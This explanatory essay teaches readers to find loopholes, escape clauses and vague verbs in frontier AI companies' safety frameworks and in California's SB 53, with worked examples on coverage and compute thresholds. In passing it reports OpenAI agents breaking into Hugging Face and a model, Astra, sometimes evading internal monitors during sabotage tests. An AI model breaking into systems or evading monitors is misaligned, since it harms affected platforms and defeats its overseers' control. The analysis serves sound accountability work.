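# Finding loopholes and escape clauses in frontier AI safety frameworks

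## What safety frameworks promise and what counts as a loophole

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous on a catastrophic scale, how it will test for them, and what it will do once a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted twelve developers with a published framework. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily, but California and the European Union now attach legal duties to them.

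A loophole in a framework is a way to comply with its wording while defeating its purpose. To find one, a reader needs to know how the parts of the document fit together and what the company wanted them to achieve.

### One promise, step by step

Most frameworks are built on a promise that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company will have certain protections in place before going further. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on such promises, works through an example about weapons.

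A safety framework's commitment starts from a threat. For example, few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, but a capable enough model could act as an expert adviser to anyone. The commitment then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which new duties begin. The Carnegie Endowment's primer places it at the point where a malicious person, coached by the model, would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Its notes roughly define this person as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and suggest that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent.

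The company then has to test the model. Ideally it would recruit people who fit that description, give them basic equipment and the model, and compare their success with that of a group working without the model. Nobody can run this experiment, because it would mean making and releasing a weapon. Companies instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen or, more often, questions that are much easier than the real task. If the model does badly on easy questions, the company can argue that it is well short of the threshold. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached the threshold, so a careful framework includes a buffer. Duties then begin when tests put the model near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed. The finding that a model has reached the threshold is the trigger, and someone must have the authority to make that finding.

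In the example, the trigger requires two safeguards. The company may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. It must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. The second safeguard protects the first, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. To check the first safeguard, a company can hire a red team, a group that attacks the safeguard and certifies it only if the attacks fail.

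In the last step, the company decides whether it can deploy the model, or even store it. It does neither until the safeguards are ready. In practice, this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

Real frameworks follow this outline unevenly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment and have provisions for updating the policy, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

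### Where frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government announced that, in the most extreme circumstances, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Four more companies joined the agreement later.

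Of those twenty, twelve have published a framework. In late 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed six that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR had already counted twelve frameworks in March 2025.

When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy, it explained in unusual detail what it had hoped the 2023 version would achieve. It wanted the policy to force its own staff to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching a model. It also hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies, and that a model reaching a threshold would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. A loophole most directly undermines the first aim, because a safeguard is no longer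 a requirement if the company can launch without it and still comply with the policy.

### Loophole, escape clause, ambiguity, breach

Critics often call anything they dislike in a framework a "loophole", so it helps to distinguish four situations. The example clauses below are invented.

| | Clause | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole | "We will not release to the public a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until an outside team has failed to break its safeguards." | Sells access to 40,000 business customers, calls it a private preview and skips the outside team. |
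| Escape clause | "We may suspend these safeguards if a competitor offers a comparable model without them." | Announces that a competitor has done so, and suspends them. |
| Honest ambiguity | "We will add safeguards when a model gives a novice significant help with a biological weapon." | Finds that novices do somewhat better with the model, while its own scientists disagree about whether that is significant. |
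| Breach | "We will publish our biological test results no later than the day of release." | Publishes them three weeks after release. |

An escape clause is stated openly, and there can be good reasons for one. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that early voluntary promises might include a release if a company outside the system is close to building more capable models. Otherwise, careless companies would take the lead while careful ones held back. A reader can object that the clause is too broad, but the company has hidden nothing. An escape clause can still contain a loophole. In the invented example, nobody has settled what "comparable" means or who decides, so the company could invoke the clause more or less when it liked.

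Ambiguity is harder to classify, because the same wording can reflect an honest difficulty at one company and be used as a loophole at another. Anthropic reported that its own thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic wrote that in cases like this it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A company that resolved every such doubt in favour of release would be using the ambiguity as a loophole. An outsider will usually struggle to tell the difference from a single decision, and a series of decisions that all favour release is better evidence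 of a loophole.

A company can breach a promise only if the promise is clear enough to break. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found many commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had kept them, which makes a clean record under such a framework weak evidence of good conduct.

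### Creative compliance

Lawyers have faced this problem before, especially in tax. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), Doreen McBarnet distinguished four responses to a law. People may comply willingly, comply while complaining, or refuse. Those with enough money or know-how can also use what she called creative compliance, which means keeping to the letter of the law while "totally undermining the policy behind the words".

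One of her examples comes from joint research with Christopher Whelan on company accounts. British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. To avoid both tests, A would take half the shares and its bank the other half. Each would appoint half the directors, but A's directors would have two votes for every one that the bank's directors had. A could then win every board vote without B legally being its subsidiary, so it could borrow heavily through B and keep the debt out of its own accounts. Well-known British companies routinely used devices of this kind in the 1980s.

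According to McBarnet, such readers look for gaps, exemptions and rigid definitions. Gaps let them argue "where does it say I can't do that?", and they rearrange their affairs to fit inside exemptions. Rigid definitions show them exactly what they must avoid. When the British authorities imposed national insurance, a payroll levy, on bonuses paid in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, employers switched to paying in fine wine. Making a vague framework more precise may therefore not be enough to repair it.

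The comparison with tax has limits. A taxpayer works with a text that a legislature wrote, and a court may eventually reject a tax avoidance scheme. McBarnet stressed that creative compliance is only a claim to compliance until somebody contests it, and that it often succeeds because nobody does. An AI company writes, interprets and can amend its own framework, and outsiders have had few places to contest its reading. The company has less need to look for gaps, since it can leave them in the draft, deliberately or not.

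Anthropic described one such opportunity in its own case. By February 2026, it doubted that it could meet its Responsible Scaling Policy's (RSP) requirements for much more capable models on its own. It wrote that it could have defined the safeguards for those models so that compliance would be easy, but that this would "undermine the intended spirit of the RSP". Instead, it loosened its unilateral commitments, including the promise to pause, and published its reasons. People who regret that decision are objecting to an amendment. Defining the safeguards to make compliance easy would have been creative compliance, which is much harder to see from outside.

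### Reading as the bad man

A reader looking for loopholes in a safety framework resembles the "bad man" described by the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes argued that anyone who wants to know the law, and nothing else, must look at it as a bad man would. The bad man cares about what the courts are likely to do to him, not about what is right, because he wants to avoid paying money or going to jail.

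Courts have so far had little to do with frameworks, so the bad man who reads one must be slightly different. He asks what the text will let him do while he can still truthfully state that he complied. He would find three loopholes in the weapons promise from the Carnegie Endowment primer. First, determined people must "reliably" fail to get the advice, but no one has fixed how many attempts they get. Second, he may pick the red team himself. Third, and most useful to him, the one conclusive experiment is impossible to run, so nobody can prove that his model has crossed the threshold unless the framework lets weaker evidence count. A framework could address these loopholes by fixing the number of attempts, requiring an independent red team, and adding a buffer.

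Holmes denied that this was cynicism. He called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life" and asked his listeners to set morality aside only for a moment, to see precisely what the law required. A hostile reading of a framework is a similar exercise. It can show that the text would permit bad conduct, but showing that the company intends such conduct requires evidence from outside the text.

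### Why a well-meant policy needs a hostile reader

A framework's wording can become a loophole even if the company is sincere. The people who wrote it know what they meant by "significant help" and would be embarrassed to argue for a lax reading, but some of them will leave. A new chief executive who didn't help write the framework will have the words but not that understanding, and may have to apply them when a competitor has just released a stronger model and the safeguards are running late. Without acting in bad faith, a tired group of managers could then ask only whether the wording allows a release and find that it does.

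Outside pressure on the companies has already changed. Anthropic wrote its first policy hoping that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time models reached the higher thresholds. In 2026 it reported that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and it gave an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for restructuring the policy. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in 2024 against expecting voluntary promises alone to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities. Stelling and colleagues also warn that, because several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, standards could fall across the industry without any one company appearing to lower its own.

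The text of a framework may also change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. Across the companies that have revised their frameworks, Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, and some of those changes may have been sensible corrections. Whoever does a hostile reading has to state which version they read, and somebody has to repeat the reading when the version changes.

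A fair objection to searching for loopholes is that it punishes candour. A company that makes more detailed commitments gives an opponent more to criticize, and it may write less next time if its careful drafting is held against it. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's policy their highest score, 34 percent against a median of 18. An opponent could easily find more loopholes in it than in a policy that promises almost nothing, because the emptier policy has so little to evade. Counting loopholes is therefore a poor way to rank companies. The search is more useful for examining individual clauses whose promises somebody is relying on.

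## Sorting each sentence by how much it obliges

Much of a safety framework is explanation, forecast or hope, and a company cannot breach a sentence in which it promises nothing. A hostile reader therefore has to find the promises before looking for ways around them. The simplest method is to label every sentence in the text.

### Preparing the text

The reader starts by identifying the exact version of the framework. Google DeepMind's page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The company released the latest, version 3.1, without a press release, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, so anyone relying on the news could easily quote an old version. A company may also have two documents in force, and a promise in one may be missing from the other. In May 2026, OpenAI added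 a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

The reader then copies out the purpose in the company's own words, because a loophole has to defeat that purpose. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its approach to "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm". OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI never offered the framework as a remedy for bias, so doing too little about biased hiring tools might be a fair complaint against the company, but it is not a loophole in this framework.

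The reader then splits the text into single commitments. OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds in each risk area. High models significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical models create a new route to it. In one sentence, OpenAI requires High models to have robust safeguards before deployment and appropriate security controls during development. Those are two commitments with different deadlines, and the company could meet one and miss the other.

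Each undertaking gets four labels: the actor who must perform it, the verb, the condition under which it applies, and the evidence that would show an outsider whether the company did it. A blank label is often the most useful result. For example, OpenAI promises to document the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders that reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The actor and verb are clear, but the evidence label is blank. The record is internal, and although employees may ask for a summary, outsiders have nothing to check.

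### "Will", "aim to", "expect", "may" and "as appropriate"

Suppose a company writes, "We will commission an outside test before release." If it releases the model without a test, it has broken its promise. "We aim to commission" would only oblige it to try. "We expect to commission" is a forecast, so the company breaks no promise if the test doesn't happen. "We may commission" commits it to nothing. "We will commission an outside test as appropriate" sounds almost as firm as the original but lets the company decide when the duty applies.

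Real frameworks combine these wordings. OpenAI "will work with third-parties" to evaluate a model independently, but only if it deems that the model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The "will" is firm, but both conditions are open to interpretation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is weaker still: "where appropriate, we may engage relevant external actors, including governments". Google DeepMind would comply with that sentence even if it consulted no one. The words after "will" also matter. OpenAI's advisers "will strive" to keep their recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which obliges them only to make an effort, and that effort favours the product schedule.

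In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as a future step: "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework". OpenAI had not broken a promise, because it had only said what it expected to do. "Will" is stronger than "expect", but the new sentence gives no date, so it would be hard to breach too.

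A company can honestly use a soft verb for something it doesn't fully control, such as whether a safeguard works. In the same post, OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces worrying activity by a model. Some alerts will be late, so "aim" is accurate, and outsiders can still compare the results with the 30-minute target. A hedge deserves more suspicion when it covers something the company fully controls, such as asking an outsider to run a test.

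### One paragraph of Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Below each one it sets an alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. One paragraph in version 3.1 of its framework contains five commitments about what happens when a model reaches an alert threshold.

| Undertaking | Actor | Verb | Condition | Evidence an outsider could check |
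|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk and how close the model is to the critical level | "we" | "will assess" | The model reaches an alert threshold | A published assessment |
| Involve internal and external experts | "we" | "involving" | "as needed" | Who the experts were and what they examined |
| Draw up and apply a response plan | Not named | "will inform" | None stated | The plan, or a summary of it |
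| Apply the framework's safeguards | Not named | "will be" central | "most response plans" | The safeguards on this model |
| Change the alert threshold | Not named | "may include" | "we assess" that the risks are acceptable and the critical level is distant | The old and new thresholds, with reasons |

Only the first row has a named actor, a firm verb and a definite condition, and it requires only an assessment, which does not by itself delay a release. In the third row, the assessment "will inform" a response plan. Google DeepMind has not quite promised that anybody will write this plan, though most people would read it that way. The fifth row allows the company to respond to a warning by changing the threshold that triggered it. This can be legitimate, because a threshold set to give early warning will sometimes trigger one too early. An outsider could judge whether a particular change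 was legitimate only with a dated record of the old and new thresholds.

Some of the evidence in the last column does exist. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on how the model compares with the critical levels, on its safeguards and on independent external testing.

The reader also has to check whether another passage strengthens a weak row. Later in its framework, Google DeepMind lists the conditions under which it will deem the risk from a model at a critical level acceptable. For misuse, these include its own assessment that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk of harm to an acceptable level. The list begins with "if" rather than "only if". Read literally, it doesn't rule out approval on other grounds, so a hostile reader would check whether the rest of the document does.

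### The affordance analysis of OpenAI's framework

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) labelled version 2 of OpenAI's framework more formally, using terms from affordance theory. Psychologists first developed the theory to describe what an object makes possible for the people around it. In its terms, a turnstile "demands" a ticket, while a sign beside an open gate only "requests" one.

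Their scale runs from "demand" through "request" and "encourage" to "allow", with "discourage" and "refuse" for actions that the text works against. People can work around all of these except a demand or a refusal. Anyone using the scale must also ask for whom, and in what circumstances, the text has each effect. Coggins and colleagues therefore coded OpenAI's text separately for three actors: the chief executive (or a designee), the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They listed quoted passages alongside the effect of each on the actor. They also compared the risks that OpenAI evaluates with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories.

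They reported three findings. The first was that the framework doesn't demand evaluation in any of the 24 risk categories. It requests some evaluation in three and some research in another three, and merely allows evaluation in the other 18. The catalogue includes unfair discrimination, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, so a framework limited to sudden or irreversible catastrophes would always cover only part of it. The lack of any demand for evaluation is more serious than the narrow coverage.

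The study's second finding was that the framework encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. The evidence is a change log entry in which OpenAI drops the terms "low" and "medium" because those levels had played no operational part in its work. This coding seems too strong, because a framework that stops mentioning a class of models leaves the company free to release them, which is "allow" on the study's own scale.

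The third finding was that the framework allows the chief executive to deploy even more dangerous models, especially if competitors have done so. This finding is based on explicit text, including a sentence that lets leadership make decisions without the advisers.

Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one framework and three actors, and did not systematically examine how the document interacts with regulation or international politics. They do not report how many people coded the passages or how often the coders agreed, which matters when a finding depends on a single word such as "encourages". Raw agreement can also make coding look more reliable than it is, because coders sometimes agree by chance. If two people each label 70 of 100 undertakings as binding and the rest as not binding, chance alone would give agreement on about 58, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A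 standard measure called Cohen's kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. If the two people agree on 80 undertakings, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

### Does the framework really guarantee nothing?

One sentence that the study didn't code seems to contradict the study's title. OpenAI writes, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". This commitment names OpenAI as the actor, flatly prohibits deployment, and sets a condition that must be met before release. If OpenAI released a High model with no safeguards at all, the breach would be clear without a theory of affordances.

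The word "sufficiently" is the study's best defence. OpenAI does not specify what level of risk would meet that standard, and its own leadership makes the final decision. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* preferred version 2 to its predecessor but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance. OpenAI also calls its lists of safeguards illustrative and warns against treating them as a definitive checklist. The sentence therefore rules out a release with no safeguards, but an outsider would struggle to show that weak safeguards were insufficient.

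Even so, the claim that the framework guarantees no "risk mitigation practices" goes too far. In its security appendix, OpenAI writes, "We will require the following practices for High capability models", and the list includes multi-factor authentication for employees. The wording is firm and the practice is specific, although the appendix is confusingly headed "Illustrative".

Coggins and colleagues also argue that the framework cannot demand anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no voluntary policy could contain a demand, however well a company drafted it, and the label would stop distinguishing good drafting from bad. They are also inconsistent, because they code the sentence that denies the advisers a veto as a refusal, which belongs to the strongest class on the scale. A sensible explanation is that the chief executive can enforce the text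 against the advisers, while nobody in the document can reliably enforce it against the chief executive. But that difference concerns power inside the company, and a reader should record it separately from the strength of the verb.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives the sentence some weight. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. OpenAI then declared, in the framework's words, that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The framework may not have caused the delay on its own, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

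The evidence also shows how hard it is to check "sufficiently". Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cybersecurity safeguards, against 59 percent for the previous model, but OpenAI did not say what rate would have been too low. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Readers could disagree over whether that disclosure is candour about a risk that other safeguards cover or proof that OpenAI released the model too soon, and the framework would not settle the disagreement.

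### Scoring frameworks against a list

Other critics start with what a good framework should contain and check how much of it is there. Stelling and colleagues did this in their grading study, using 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices, compared five companies' 2025 frameworks with a standard from the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Under the code, developers should set clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and explain how these guide decisions. The institute found that OpenAI describes its thresholds mostly in words, with no clear link to particular tests. It found no framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

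Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, though they speak only for themselves. They gave no scores and used three broad criteria: whether a framework manages the threats people already understand, improves understanding of the rest, and allows for threats nobody has yet identified. They compare this to crossing a minefield, where avoiding the mines you can detect is not enough. Most of the five frameworks they reviewed attempted the first task, but the third was largely absent. None stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. They reviewed OpenAI's December 2023 text, so their verdict on it may not apply to version 2.

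Collman and colleagues also use a helpful method for labelling sentences, which is to insert the words that a company left out. Google DeepMind's "models that pose risks of severe harm" becomes models that "we assess to" pose such risks. This shows that the duty depends on the company noticing the danger. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind itself writes "we assess that" before several key conditions, which makes this dependence explicit but doesn't bind the company any more tightly.

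A framework can score well on lists like these and still have a loophole, because a single gap may barely lower the total. A framework that meets 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria scores 95 percent even if, like the invented clause about public release, it does not cover private previews. Graders may also give credit for a topic without looking at the verb. OpenAI's passage on outside testing would satisfy a criterion such as "describes independent evaluation," even though OpenAI decides when such testing is warranted.

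xAI's framework of August 2025 is a real example of the same problem. It had the numbers that other companies' frameworks mostly lacked. The model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A grader looking for measurable thresholds would have to give xAI credit. But the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied the numbers to any particular safeguards, so a model could miss both targets without triggering a specified response.

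## Checking whether the policy covers the model and binds the company

Even a firm promise is no use if the policy doesn't cover the model in question. After sorting the commitments in a safety framework, a reader should check which models they apply to and whether anyone could enforce them. A company's policy may cover a model that the law doesn't, or leave out one that the law covers.

### How a model falls outside a policy

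The easiest way for a company to leave a model out of its policy is to say it isn't a frontier model. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, though it advertised the model as a clear improvement on GPT-4o, particularly at coding. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a system card. A month later Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, added that the model offered no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3, another OpenAI model.

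This is a reasonable argument about risk, because a company that has tested a stronger model already knows something about a weaker one. It is less convincing as a rule for deciding which models a policy covers. GPT-4.1 was an advance on GPT-4o but not on o3, which OpenAI released two days later, so whoever chooses the comparison decides whether GPT-4.1 counts as "frontier". A short report on every release, with a fuller one for the strongest models, would remove most of the incentive to argue about the label.

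Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model for safety but considered the release experimental, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published one in mid-April, about three weeks after launch and before general availability, but by then it had also opened the model to people with free accounts. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Calling a release "experimental" may describe how finished the product is, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who can misuse it.

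A model can also fall outside a policy because the company keeps it for internal use. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report, which assesses its models' dangers, every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks of two kinds, and that these significantly exceed the risks of models in an earlier report. The two kinds are sabotage by a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) and the automation of research. At a minimum, Anthropic will include any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

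That minimum is well drafted because it depends on what Anthropic does with the model, which leaves less room for opinion. But the rule for internal models omits biological and chemical weapons, presumably because outsiders can't use a model that stays inside the company. A thief or a malicious employee still could. Anthropic also leaves open whether a model offered only to selected customers is "publicly deployed", "internally deployed" or neither.

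Between Risk Reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. Suppose it releases three models, each 10 percent better than the last on some test, and calls none of these steps significant. If it has published nothing about the first two, it must compare the third with the model before them, and the gap is 33 percent (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331). This makes it harder to avoid the analysis by releasing a series of small improvements. A system card counts as a public analysis, so publishing one with each release would mean comparing each new model only with the last, but readers would at least have the cards.

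Anthropic decides what "significantly" means, which is the weak point. The periodic reports partly make up for this, but with a delay. A report may describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so it could take almost seven months for a report to cover a model released just after that date.

### What California requires

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) turned some voluntary promises into legal duties in January 2026. It requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and risks from internal use.

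California sets no minimum standard for most of these. A company can comply by describing a weak approach and then following it, but the law adds a penalty for publishing a strong promise and ignoring it. This may give cautious lawyers a reason to promise less.

The company's other main duties concern disclosure. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. It may redact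 trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must generally describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

The definition of catastrophic risk has two parts, and both must be present. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

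- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

*California's SB 53*, an explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the harm and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, which makes the law look broader than it is. The words "single incident" also narrow the law. If a model helped criminals steal $2 million from each of a thousand companies in unconnected attacks, the losses would total $2 billion, but a lawyer could argue that no single incident came close to the limit.

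The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2 percent of revenue per violation. The law also has two escape clauses. It doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the developer's contract with a federal government body, or where federal law overrides it.

### Which duties follow the developer and which follow the model

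SB 53 applies one test to companies and another to models. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, at least one frontier model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company therefore can't avoid the revenue test by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary. But a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell would not count as large, however powerful its models.

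| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Which models it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report at release | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise risk assessments | New or substantially modified frontier models |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Frontier models used internally |
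| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | All frontier developers | Frontier models (reports on others are voluntary) |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | All foundation models |

"Foundation model" in the last row is a much wider category that covers any general-purpose model trained on broad data, whatever its size. An employee who works on these risks is therefore protected if they warn the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger from a smaller model, even though the company doesn't have to report an incident involving that model.

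The penalty clause covers fewer companies than the table because California's $1 million penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trained a frontier model and concealed a serious incident would break the law but would not face this penalty.

The law also makes some of the labels that companies used in 2025 less useful as loopholes. Making a model available to a third party counts as deploying it, so a company that had opened a frontier model to the public could not deny deploying it by calling it "experimental". The law makes an exception for access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A hostile reader would try to apply that exception to a large "private preview", though the argument would be weaker for 40,000 paying customers than for fifty testers.

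### Working the compute threshold

California defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single calculations such as multiplications. The total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers or actions, has become a large part of training.

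A common rule of thumb for the first stage, known as pretraining, is six operations for each parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). If a company trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, it uses about

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

Reinforcement learning then adds 2 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 9.2 × 10^25. The company can release this model without a transparency report. Six months later, it trains the same model further, using another 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The total is now 1.07 × 10^26, so the updated model is a frontier model even though the extra training was modest, and the company must publish a report when it releases the update.

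SB 53's running total closes a gap in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 treated later training separately. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's fine-tuning clause covered a model only if the original model was already covered and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The later training in the example used 3.5 × 10^25 operations, which would have been enough, but the clause would not have applied because the original model was too small.

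A company could also stay under SB 53's compute threshold by training two specialist models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and sending every question to the more suitable one. The pair would use 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but the law counts each model separately. Another way would be distillation, which means training a small model from scratch on a large model's answers. SB 53 counts the original training run and later changes to an existing model, and reading that to include the large model's training would be a stretch. The company would still have duties for the large model, which would remain a frontier model even if the company never released it.

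The threshold already excludes important models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quoted his remark that many had used "considerably less" and pointed to a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. These models therefore fall below the threshold even with the later training that California counts.

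SB 53 still applies to Anthropic, because "most" implies that at least one model exceeded the law's compute threshold, and one is enough to make the company a frontier developer. But the law does not require transparency or incident reports for the models below the threshold, and the framework that Anthropic must publish does not have to cover them. Any such duties for those models come from Anthropic's own policy, which has no compute threshold, or from other laws.

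A company that never crosses the threshold escapes much more, because it isn't a frontier developer and has none of the duties in the table. Companies may soon be able to build highly capable models without crossing it. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic had used 3 × 10^26 operations for Fable, one of its strongest models, and that newer training methods could achieve the same with a third as much, or 10^26. The law applies only above that number. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show how a fixed threshold can exempt increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient.

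The legislature expected this problem and required California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, which they usually can't today because companies rarely publish their training compute. It can only make recommendations, so any change to the number would need a new law.

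Companies are also discussing pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on it. A loss limit would account for more efficient pretraining, which a compute threshold misses. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so a company could greatly improve a model in that stage without moving closer to the limit.

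### New York, Illinois and the European Union

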